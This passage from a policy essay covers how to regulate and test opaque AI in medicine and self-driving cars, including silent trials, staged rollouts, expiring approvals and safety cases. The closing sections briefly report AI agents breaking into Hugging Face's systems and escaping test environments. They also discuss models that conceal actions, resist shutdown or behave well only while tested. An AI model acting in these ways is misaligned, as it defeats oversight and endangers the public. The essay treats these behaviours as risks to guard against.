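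EU data protection law also gives people a right to an explanation when a machine makes a significant decision about them without human involvement. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that a company must explain the procedure it actually applied in a way the person can understand, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. This could matter for a hospital that let software turn patients away by itself, but much less for one where a doctor makes the decision.

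The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for uses the Act lists as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027, and those for medical devices and other regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed exempting medical devices from most of these duties.

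### Whether Europe and Australia ban opaque medical AI

Prince and Savulescu partly motivate their case against blanket bans by citing the law. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, they write of black-box systems that strict regulations in places like Australia and Europe "prohibit their use without adequate transparency". The legal texts do not support this as a description of current law. In Europe an opaque device can be sold today if it has enough clinical evidence, and from 2028 it will also need to be transparent in the limited sense of Article 13. If "adequate transparency" means only that, the claim will become true of Europe, but such a rule is much weaker than the automatic ban they oppose.

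The claim fits Australia even less well. Its medical device rules require safety, performance and clinical evidence, but they do not require anyone to be able to explain an output. Like the United States, Australia exempts some decision software for health professionals. The software must not be meant to replace a professional's judgement, but, unlike the American exemption, Australia's does not require that the professional be able to review the basis of each recommendation. In 2024 the government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, including transparency, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead.

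Prince and Savulescu's ethical argument doesn't depend on this point. A hospital or ethics committee might still refuse an opaque system, and Prince and Savulescu's conditions would help it decide.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's medical device rules date from 2002 and resemble older EU law. They require companies to provide evidence of safety and performance, but not to explain how their software reaches its results. Under the old classifications, companies could certify some diagnostic software themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been working to bring more of it under outside review. Britain also accepts many devices approved under EU rules.

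The MHRA has encouraged transparency without making it a condition of sale. In 2024 it published principles with the FDA and Canada's regulator under which developers should communicate a device's purpose, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. It also runs the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators test new products together. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. In October 2026 British and American officials were still discussing how to develop rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

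### Careful and competent drivers

The UK is more specific about cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making roads safer than they would be without them. The government planned to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots before that.

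The first aim is stricter than RAND's 10% rule, which compares cars with the average driver. Nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers alone, but British courts already use a similar standard when they judge dangerous driving, by asking what a careful driver would have done in the situation. Regulators could ask the same about a car that enters a closed lane, even if it hits nobody.

The two aims also complement each other in the hypothetical city where AI driving saves 85 people and kills 25 others. The cars meet the second aim because they make the city's roads safer. But if most of the 25 used wheelchairs and died because the cars failed to detect them, the cars could still fail the first aim, because a careful driver would have seen them.

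The Act makes a company answerable for how each authorized vehicle drives, but it does not require anyone to understand the driving software. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent more of them, not to assign blame. Their job includes finding out why a vehicle failed, even if its software is opaque.

The United States has no comparable federal standard. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal rules, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lights. No federal agency has to approve the driving software before the vehicles carry the public. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports and can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. States may require more. California requires permits, which is how it could ban Waymo's cars from freeways. Federal testing contributed little to Waymo's good record,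 and a less safe company could start carrying passengers in a more permissive state before it had any record.

### Chatbots that give medical advice

Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. The American exemption for decision support covers only software for professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that the agency's device policies still apply to device software meant for patients. A company would therefore need authorization to sell a chatbot for diagnosing chest pain, but generally not to sell a general-purpose chatbot that it says is not for diagnosis, even if millions of people describe their chest pain to it. The MHRA took a similar position in 2023 on language models whose developers make no medical claims, and EU device law also depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose.

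Oddly, the law puts a heavier burden on a company that says its product is for treatment. Limbic has to supervise its therapy service, exclude vulnerable patients and report to the FDA. Yet anyone can discuss their depression with a general-purpose model that has none of Limbic's checks, even though such models did worse in Limbic's study.

General-purpose models have other legal duties, but few concern medicine. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document these models and summarize their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI. None of these duties sets a minimum accuracy for medical answers or requires an alignment guarantee. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive health claims, and a California law in force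 since January 2026 bars AI from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice.

European law will soon make it easier to sue after an injury. Under a directive that covers products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its maker can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. Lawyers may dispute whether a chatbot's bad advice is a defect in the software or just information, which the directive does not treat as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult for the victim to prove, a court can presume one once the victim shows that it is likely. The maker then has to rebut the presumption, which may be hard if it cannot explain its model's answer.

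## Procedures that could settle individual cases

Courts can award compensation after a system has harmed someone, but a hospital or a city has to decide beforehand whether to use it. People who disagree about opaque AI in general may still agree on how to test a particular system and on what would make them withdraw it.

### Silent running

In a silent run, a hospital checks a system's predictions on new patients without showing the predictions to doctors, as Mass General Brigham did when it tested Epic's sepsis model.

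*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network, built in Toronto, that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which infants will need surgery. On images held back from the original data, it had an AUC of 0.90. On 523 kidneys from new patients, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the network flagged every kidney as needing surgery. The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age barely helped. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the AUC to 0.84, and after retraining, the network reached 0.92 on a second group of new patients. The network also produced heat maps of the areas that influenced each prediction, but the team found the fault by testing it on new patients.

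Silent runs can reveal practical failures too. *STEP* (2026), a paper on AI for pathology, points out that old data cannot fully show whether a hospital's computers will identify the right patients and return a prediction in time to be useful. It cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries. No formal guidelines exist for such evaluations, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write them, wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool.

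A silent run cannot show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the predictions. It can also miss problems that affect only users. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's clinics in Nairobi discovered only after their AI tool went live that slow computers were delaying its feedback.

Testing an alert silently can also let patients die whom it would have saved. If an alert would save one patient in 143, as the Taiwanese electrocardiogram alert may have done, a silent run on 5,000 patients would lead to about 35 such deaths. But an alert with a fault like the Toronto network's, if switched on during that time, would save nobody and would overwhelm doctors with false alarms. A hospital should therefore decide in advance how long the silent run will last. Withholding a prediction that a patient is about to die is defensible while nobody knows whether such predictions are right, but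 becomes less defensible as evidence accumulates.

London favours local testing, and *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) argues for it. Silent running could also settle much of his dispute with Rudin, because a hospital can run an opaque model and an interpretable one on the same patients at little extra cost. Those who stress the harm of delay could accept a short run. For people who fear powerful general-purpose AI, a silent run is reassuring only if the system can do nothing except make predictions. A system that can act could do harm during the test itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

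### Randomized rollout

A hospital group can rarely install an alert everywhere at once, so it can choose at random which wards get it first. Comparing the wards shows whether the alert helps patients. The waiting wards can run it without showing its warnings, as Penda did with clinicians who did not yet have its tool. Researchers could then compare visits in which a warning appeared with visits in which one would have appeared.

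An independent board can stop the rollout early under rules set in advance. Boards usually require stronger evidence to stop for benefit than for harm. *Inpatient versus outpatient management of young infants with a single low-mortality-risk sign*, a trial in Africa and south Asia that did not involve AI, set its threshold for harm at a p-value of 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time. Its thresholds for benefit were 0.00005 after a quarter of the infants had enrolled, 0.0039 after half and 0.0184 after three-quarters. The final result of the Taiwanese trial, with a p-value of about 0.035, would not have met any of the thresholds for benefit.

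The caution is justified because trials that stop early tend to exaggerate the benefit. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials. In those that stopped early, the treatment typically appeared to cut the risk by 55% when the true figure was 39%, but it was harmful in fewer than 1% of them. They found that a trial needs about 250 deaths, or other events it is counting, to keep the exaggeration below five percentage points. If 4% of patients die, that means about 6,300 patients.

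A board should also watch each hospital separately. In *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)*, a Swedish trial of cutting unnecessary tests in intensive care, a safety group receives monthly death figures for every unit and can recommend suspending the change in a single unit. A similar rule might have stopped the kidney alert at the two non-teaching hospitals where more patients died with the alert than without it. But repeated checks produce false alarms. If 20 hospitals each apply the 0.05 test once to a harmless alert, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to show harm. Crossing the threshold should therefore trigger a pause and an investigation, not a permanent ban.

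Stanford Medicine (2025) warns that developers may update a tool before its trial ends. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a proposal to allow such updates under the trial's supervision. The trial would then test both the model and the company's process for updating it, which is closer to what a hospital buys.

This procedure supplies the evidence London asks for. Supporters of RAND's argument should like it because some patients get the system immediately. Rudin could ask for a third set of wards that use an interpretable model, which would show whether doctors do better with a system they can understand.

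### Approval that expires

A regulator can also approve a system on early evidence and let the approval lapse unless the company supplies data on patient outcomes by a set date. The FDA's TEMPO pilot similarly allows early use in exchange for later evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who found that few devices had been tested on patient outcomes, argue that FDA clearance alone should no longer be enough to show that a device is ready for use.

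Automatic expiry matters because regulators find it hard to withdraw a product that is already in use. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that the company complete another trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023. If the approval had expired, the company would have had to prove that the drug worked, instead of the FDA having to make the case for removing it.

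However, expiry could remove a system that works. If an alert prevents 50 deaths a year and its data arrive six months late, the gap could lead to 25 more deaths. A regulator could stop new sales first and let hospitals that already have the alert keep it for a limited time. But each extension gives the company less reason to finish the trial.

People who emphasize the harm caused by delay would probably like this procedure best. London could accept it if it required a randomized trial, and Rudin could add a requirement that the company report, before each renewal, how well an interpretable model performs. The procedure offers little to people who fear an uncontrollable AI, because the harm they fear might happen before the approval expired.

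### Patients who cannot wait

American patients with a serious illness and no satisfactory approved treatment can seek an experimental drug through the FDA's expanded access programme. The US Government Accountability Office found that the FDA allowed 99% of nearly 5,800 requests in the fiscal years 2012 to 2015. The Right to Try Act of 2018 created another route, without FDA or ethics board approval, for drugs that have completed a first round of safety trials. Companies have reported supplying only a few drugs a year this way. Neither route obliges a company to supply the drug, so removing the need for FDA approval did not help patients whom the company had refused.

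Wide access outside trials can also delay the evidence. In the 1990s tens of thousands of American women with breast cancer received very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow or stem cell transplants. Many could get the treatment without joining a trial, so researchers struggled to recruit participants. The trials eventually found that the treatment did not help women live longer than standard treatment did.

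Similar access to opaque AI could help a dying patient for whom a system has suggested an unusual drug, or a remote clinic with no doctor. Prince and Savulescu would relax their conditions in both situations. This access would settle whether a particular patient may try the system, but it would provide little evidence about whether the system works, because there would be no comparison group. The company should at least have to report every outcome, and patients who can join a trial should be offered the trial first. London could accept such access where a trial is impossible. The argument does not extend to Bostrom's superintelligence, because a dying patient can accept a risk only for herself, not for everyone else.

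### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. A hospital might make a safety case that using a ward alert on adult wards will not increase deaths. It would have to show that the alert is accurate on the hospital's own patients, that doctors respond sensibly to it, and that staff will notice if it stops working. A silent run could support the first point, a randomized rollout the second, and a drill the third. Critics can then challenge the weakest step instead of arguing about opacity in general.

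A safety case can also become a way of defending a decision already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious dangers. Someone outside the company should therefore have access to the AI system to look for ways it could fail, and the authority to reject the safety case.

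*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes arguments that developers of advanced AI could use to show that their systems are safe. A developer might show that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that its controls would stop the model from causing one, or that the model can be trusted. The first argument fails as models become more capable. The 2026 breakouts weakened the second, and nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a model can be trusted.

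All four camps could accept the format but disagree about how strong the evidence must be. Rudin could add that an interpretable model makes several steps easier to prove. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect every case for deploying a superintelligence built with current methods to fail.

### How safe is safe enough

A safety case needs a standard for "safe enough", and three common ones can give different answers.

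British safety law often requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel, a court explained that this means taking a precaution unless its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A second standard, used for railways, requires a new system to be at least as good as the one it replaces. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) set a third, which would license automated driving only if it promised to reduce harm compared with human driving. The commission called this a "positive balance of risks".

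In the city where human drivers kill 100 people a year, either of two fleets could replace them. The first would kill 60 people a year, or 45 with better sensors that cost $20 million a year. The second would also kill 100, and nobody knows a practical way to make it safer.

| | Kills 60, or 45 with better sensors | Kills 100, no practicable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | Reject without the sensors | Accept |
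| At least as good as what it replaces | Accept | Accept |
| Positive balance of risks | Accept | Reject |

The sensors would cost about $1.3 million for each death prevented. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million, so leaving them out would be hard to justify. But if fitting them took a year, banning the cars until then would lead to 40 more deaths. It would be better to allow the cars now and set a deadline for the sensors.

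On its own, the British standard could allow a fleet deadlier than human drivers if nobody could practicably make it safer. Regulators therefore usually add an upper limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the risk of death for members of the public, which happens to equal the risk from human drivers in the invented city.

The overall balance of risks can also be positive when one group's risk has doubled. The German commission added that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people, but it did not say how much extra risk a group may bear before this rule applies.

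Rudin's rule against black boxes resembles the British standard, since it treats opacity as a risk to remove when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. RAND's argument fits the German standard. None of the three standards works well for a model more capable than people, because such a model replaces nothing comparable, nobody can calculate the balance, and the risk might still be enormous after every practicable precaution.

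### Models that hospitals build themselves

Many academic medical centres build their own AI systems, and most believe these are exempt from FDA oversight, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. In a 2026 opinion article, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argued that Congress should create a specific framework for models that these centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he opposes both applying the rules for commercial devices to such models and leaving them unregulated. Three experts interviewed by RAPS supported the plan.

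The proposal makes sense because a centre can test a model on the patient population it will serve and retrain it when that population changes. But a centre that checks its own work may overlook faults or be reluctant to abandon a project. Gottlieb also has an interest in the outcome. According to a conference biography, Joint Meeting's *Scott Gotlieb*, he sits on the executive committee of the board of Mount Sinai Health System, an academic centre in New York, and on the board of Tempus AI.

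One possible model is the American system for medical laboratories, which Penn LDI describes as a way to add safety without hampering innovation. Inspectors certify laboratories, which must also analyse test samples correctly. AI inspectors could send each centre a hidden set of cases. But such a test might have missed the Toronto network's fault if the inspectors had supplied JPEG files. Each centre would still need a silent run through its own equipment, and the results should go to someone outside the centre.

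Other proposals would create supervised testing programs, often called sandboxes. UC Health's *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026) proposes that the federal government create them, and several states are already pursuing their own. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work, not policy (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). A sandbox will help provide that proof only if it requires a comparison group.

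### The hospital alert

A hospital should first run the alert silently for a few months and check its errors by age, sex, ethnicity and type of ward. If the alert does well, the hospital should randomize the rollout and measure deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 4.3% to 3.6%, the trial would need about 24,000 patients, and more if it randomized whole wards. Most hospitals would have to pool their patients with those of other hospitals.

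Patients on wards with the alert risk needless tests and treatment, while those on other wards may miss a warning that would have saved them. Drawing lots is a fair way to divide these risks while nobody knows which is greater.

The hospital should suspend the alert if deaths rise past the board's threshold, if the alert starts missing many more dying patients, or if a change to the records system alters its inputs. It should also withdraw an alert that doctors ignore. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, the organizers planned to intervene if practices averaged fewer than five recordings a month. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found limited direct evidence of how organizations monitor and retire models in practice.

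### The driverless car

A car's software can run silently while a human drives, but this test shows less than it does for a ward alert, because when the software would have braked and the human did not, nobody can observe how other drivers would have reacted. The company also needs tests with safety drivers and staged hazards such as lane closures, then a gradual release with a separate safety case for each type of road. Regulators should compare injury crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads, since deaths are too rare to guide early decisions.

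Passengers accept some of the risk during the release, but pedestrians, cyclists and road workers do not. That is a reason to start the release where few of them are exposed and to check early whether the cars detect everyone equally well.

Waymo could suspend any update that led to 15 injury crashes in its first ten million miles, which the fleet drives in about a month. By its own count, the company has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so it should expect about seven over that distance. An update that was no worse would have only a 0.4% chance of being suspended, while one that tripled the crash rate would have about a 90% chance. Even at triple the rate, the cars would have only about half as many injury crashes as human drivers in Waymo's benchmark. Suspension would still be right, because the company could go back to the previous version instead of to human driving.

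Some triggers should not require an injury. A car that repeatedly enters closed lanes should immediately lose access to that type of road, as Waymo's did in California.

### The general-purpose model

A general-purpose model can go through much the same steps as a ward alert when it has one defined use. In the Kenyan trial of Penda's tool, patients were told that AI would assist their clinicians, and research assistants independent of the clinics followed up to look for harm (Agweyu and colleagues). A single event may be enough to stop the use of a chatbot that talks directly to patients. The protocol for *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, a trial with elite athletes, requires suspending all sessions if any participant attempts suicide.

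A clinic can use such a trial to learn whether the model helps its patients, but the trial does not show that the same model is safe when someone gives it internet access and a long task. Staged trials are a poor way to test for that kind of safety.

If the feared harm is rare, the early stages will probably miss it. Suppose a model causes a disaster once in a million uses and its developer releases it in stages of 1,000, 100,000 and ten million uses. The first two stages have a 90% chance of passing without a disaster, but the third would cause about ten.

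A stopping rule also works only if stopping ends the harm, and a developer cannot recall a model that has escaped or one whose weights it has published. A rule that takes effect only after a disaster is useless if the first disaster could kill a billion people.

The trial would miss some harms. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to prescribe more antibiotics, resistant bacteria may spread to patients on every ward, so comparing wards with and without the alert would not reveal the harm. Researchers would also miss harm to people outside the trial if an AI agent put malicious code into public software.

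For open-ended use, the developer would therefore need a safety case before releasing a model or using it heavily inside the company. Outside experts with full access to the model should check whether it could cause a catastrophe or get around its controls. Everyone bears the risk in the meantime, including people who never use AI. The developer should suspend a model that leaves its test environment, conceals what it has done or resists shutdown, even if nobody is hurt. That rule would have required developers to suspend the models that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic instead paused some evaluations.

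Developers could also release a model in stages by expanding its abilities rather than its number of users. They might let it answer questions first, then run programs, and only later use the internet. This limits the damage from an early failure. But they must still judge from the restricted model how it will behave with more freedom, and a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave well only until the restrictions are lifted.
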